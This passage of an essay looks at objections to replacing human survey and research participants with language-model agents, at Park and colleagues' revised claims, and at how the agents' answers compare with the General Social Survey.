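Some critics object to replacing people with simulations even if the stereotyping can be fixed. Agnew and colleagues make this case in *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024), as do Kapania and colleagues in *Simulacrum of stories* (2025), which considers language models as participants in qualitative research. Research and polling give people a say in decisions that affect them, which even an accurate prediction of their answers can't do. An agent can't refuse to take part or tell researchers that they have asked the wrong question. The Pew Research Center similarly says that the core point of polling is to ask real people about their views.

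This objection has some force against the project's original ambitions. In the 2025 Stanford HAI article, Park expected such agents to "power a lot of future policymaking and science". In the more careful 2026 version, Park and colleagues write that their findings "do not establish that simulated observations can, or should, replace human observations". They recommend using agents to explore questions and study designs before collecting human data, and want separate validation for any use that depends on group differences or the distribution of opinion in a population.

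The objection is less severe for interview-based agents in one respect, because participants consented to the simulation and can withdraw their data, whereas a demographic prompt can produce a "Black woman of 50" without anyone's involvement. But consenting to one interview doesn't give participants a say in every later question that researchers ask the agent.

When a good survey has already asked a question, its results are also a better guide to what a population thinks than any of these agents. Park's team compared the agents with the public 2022 GSS, which had surveyed different people two years earlier. On the 132 questions that allowed a comparison, an average of 7.1% of the old survey's answers would have to change for their distribution to match the participants'. The figure was 10.6% for combined agents, 12.5% for interview agents and 24.4% for demographic agents.
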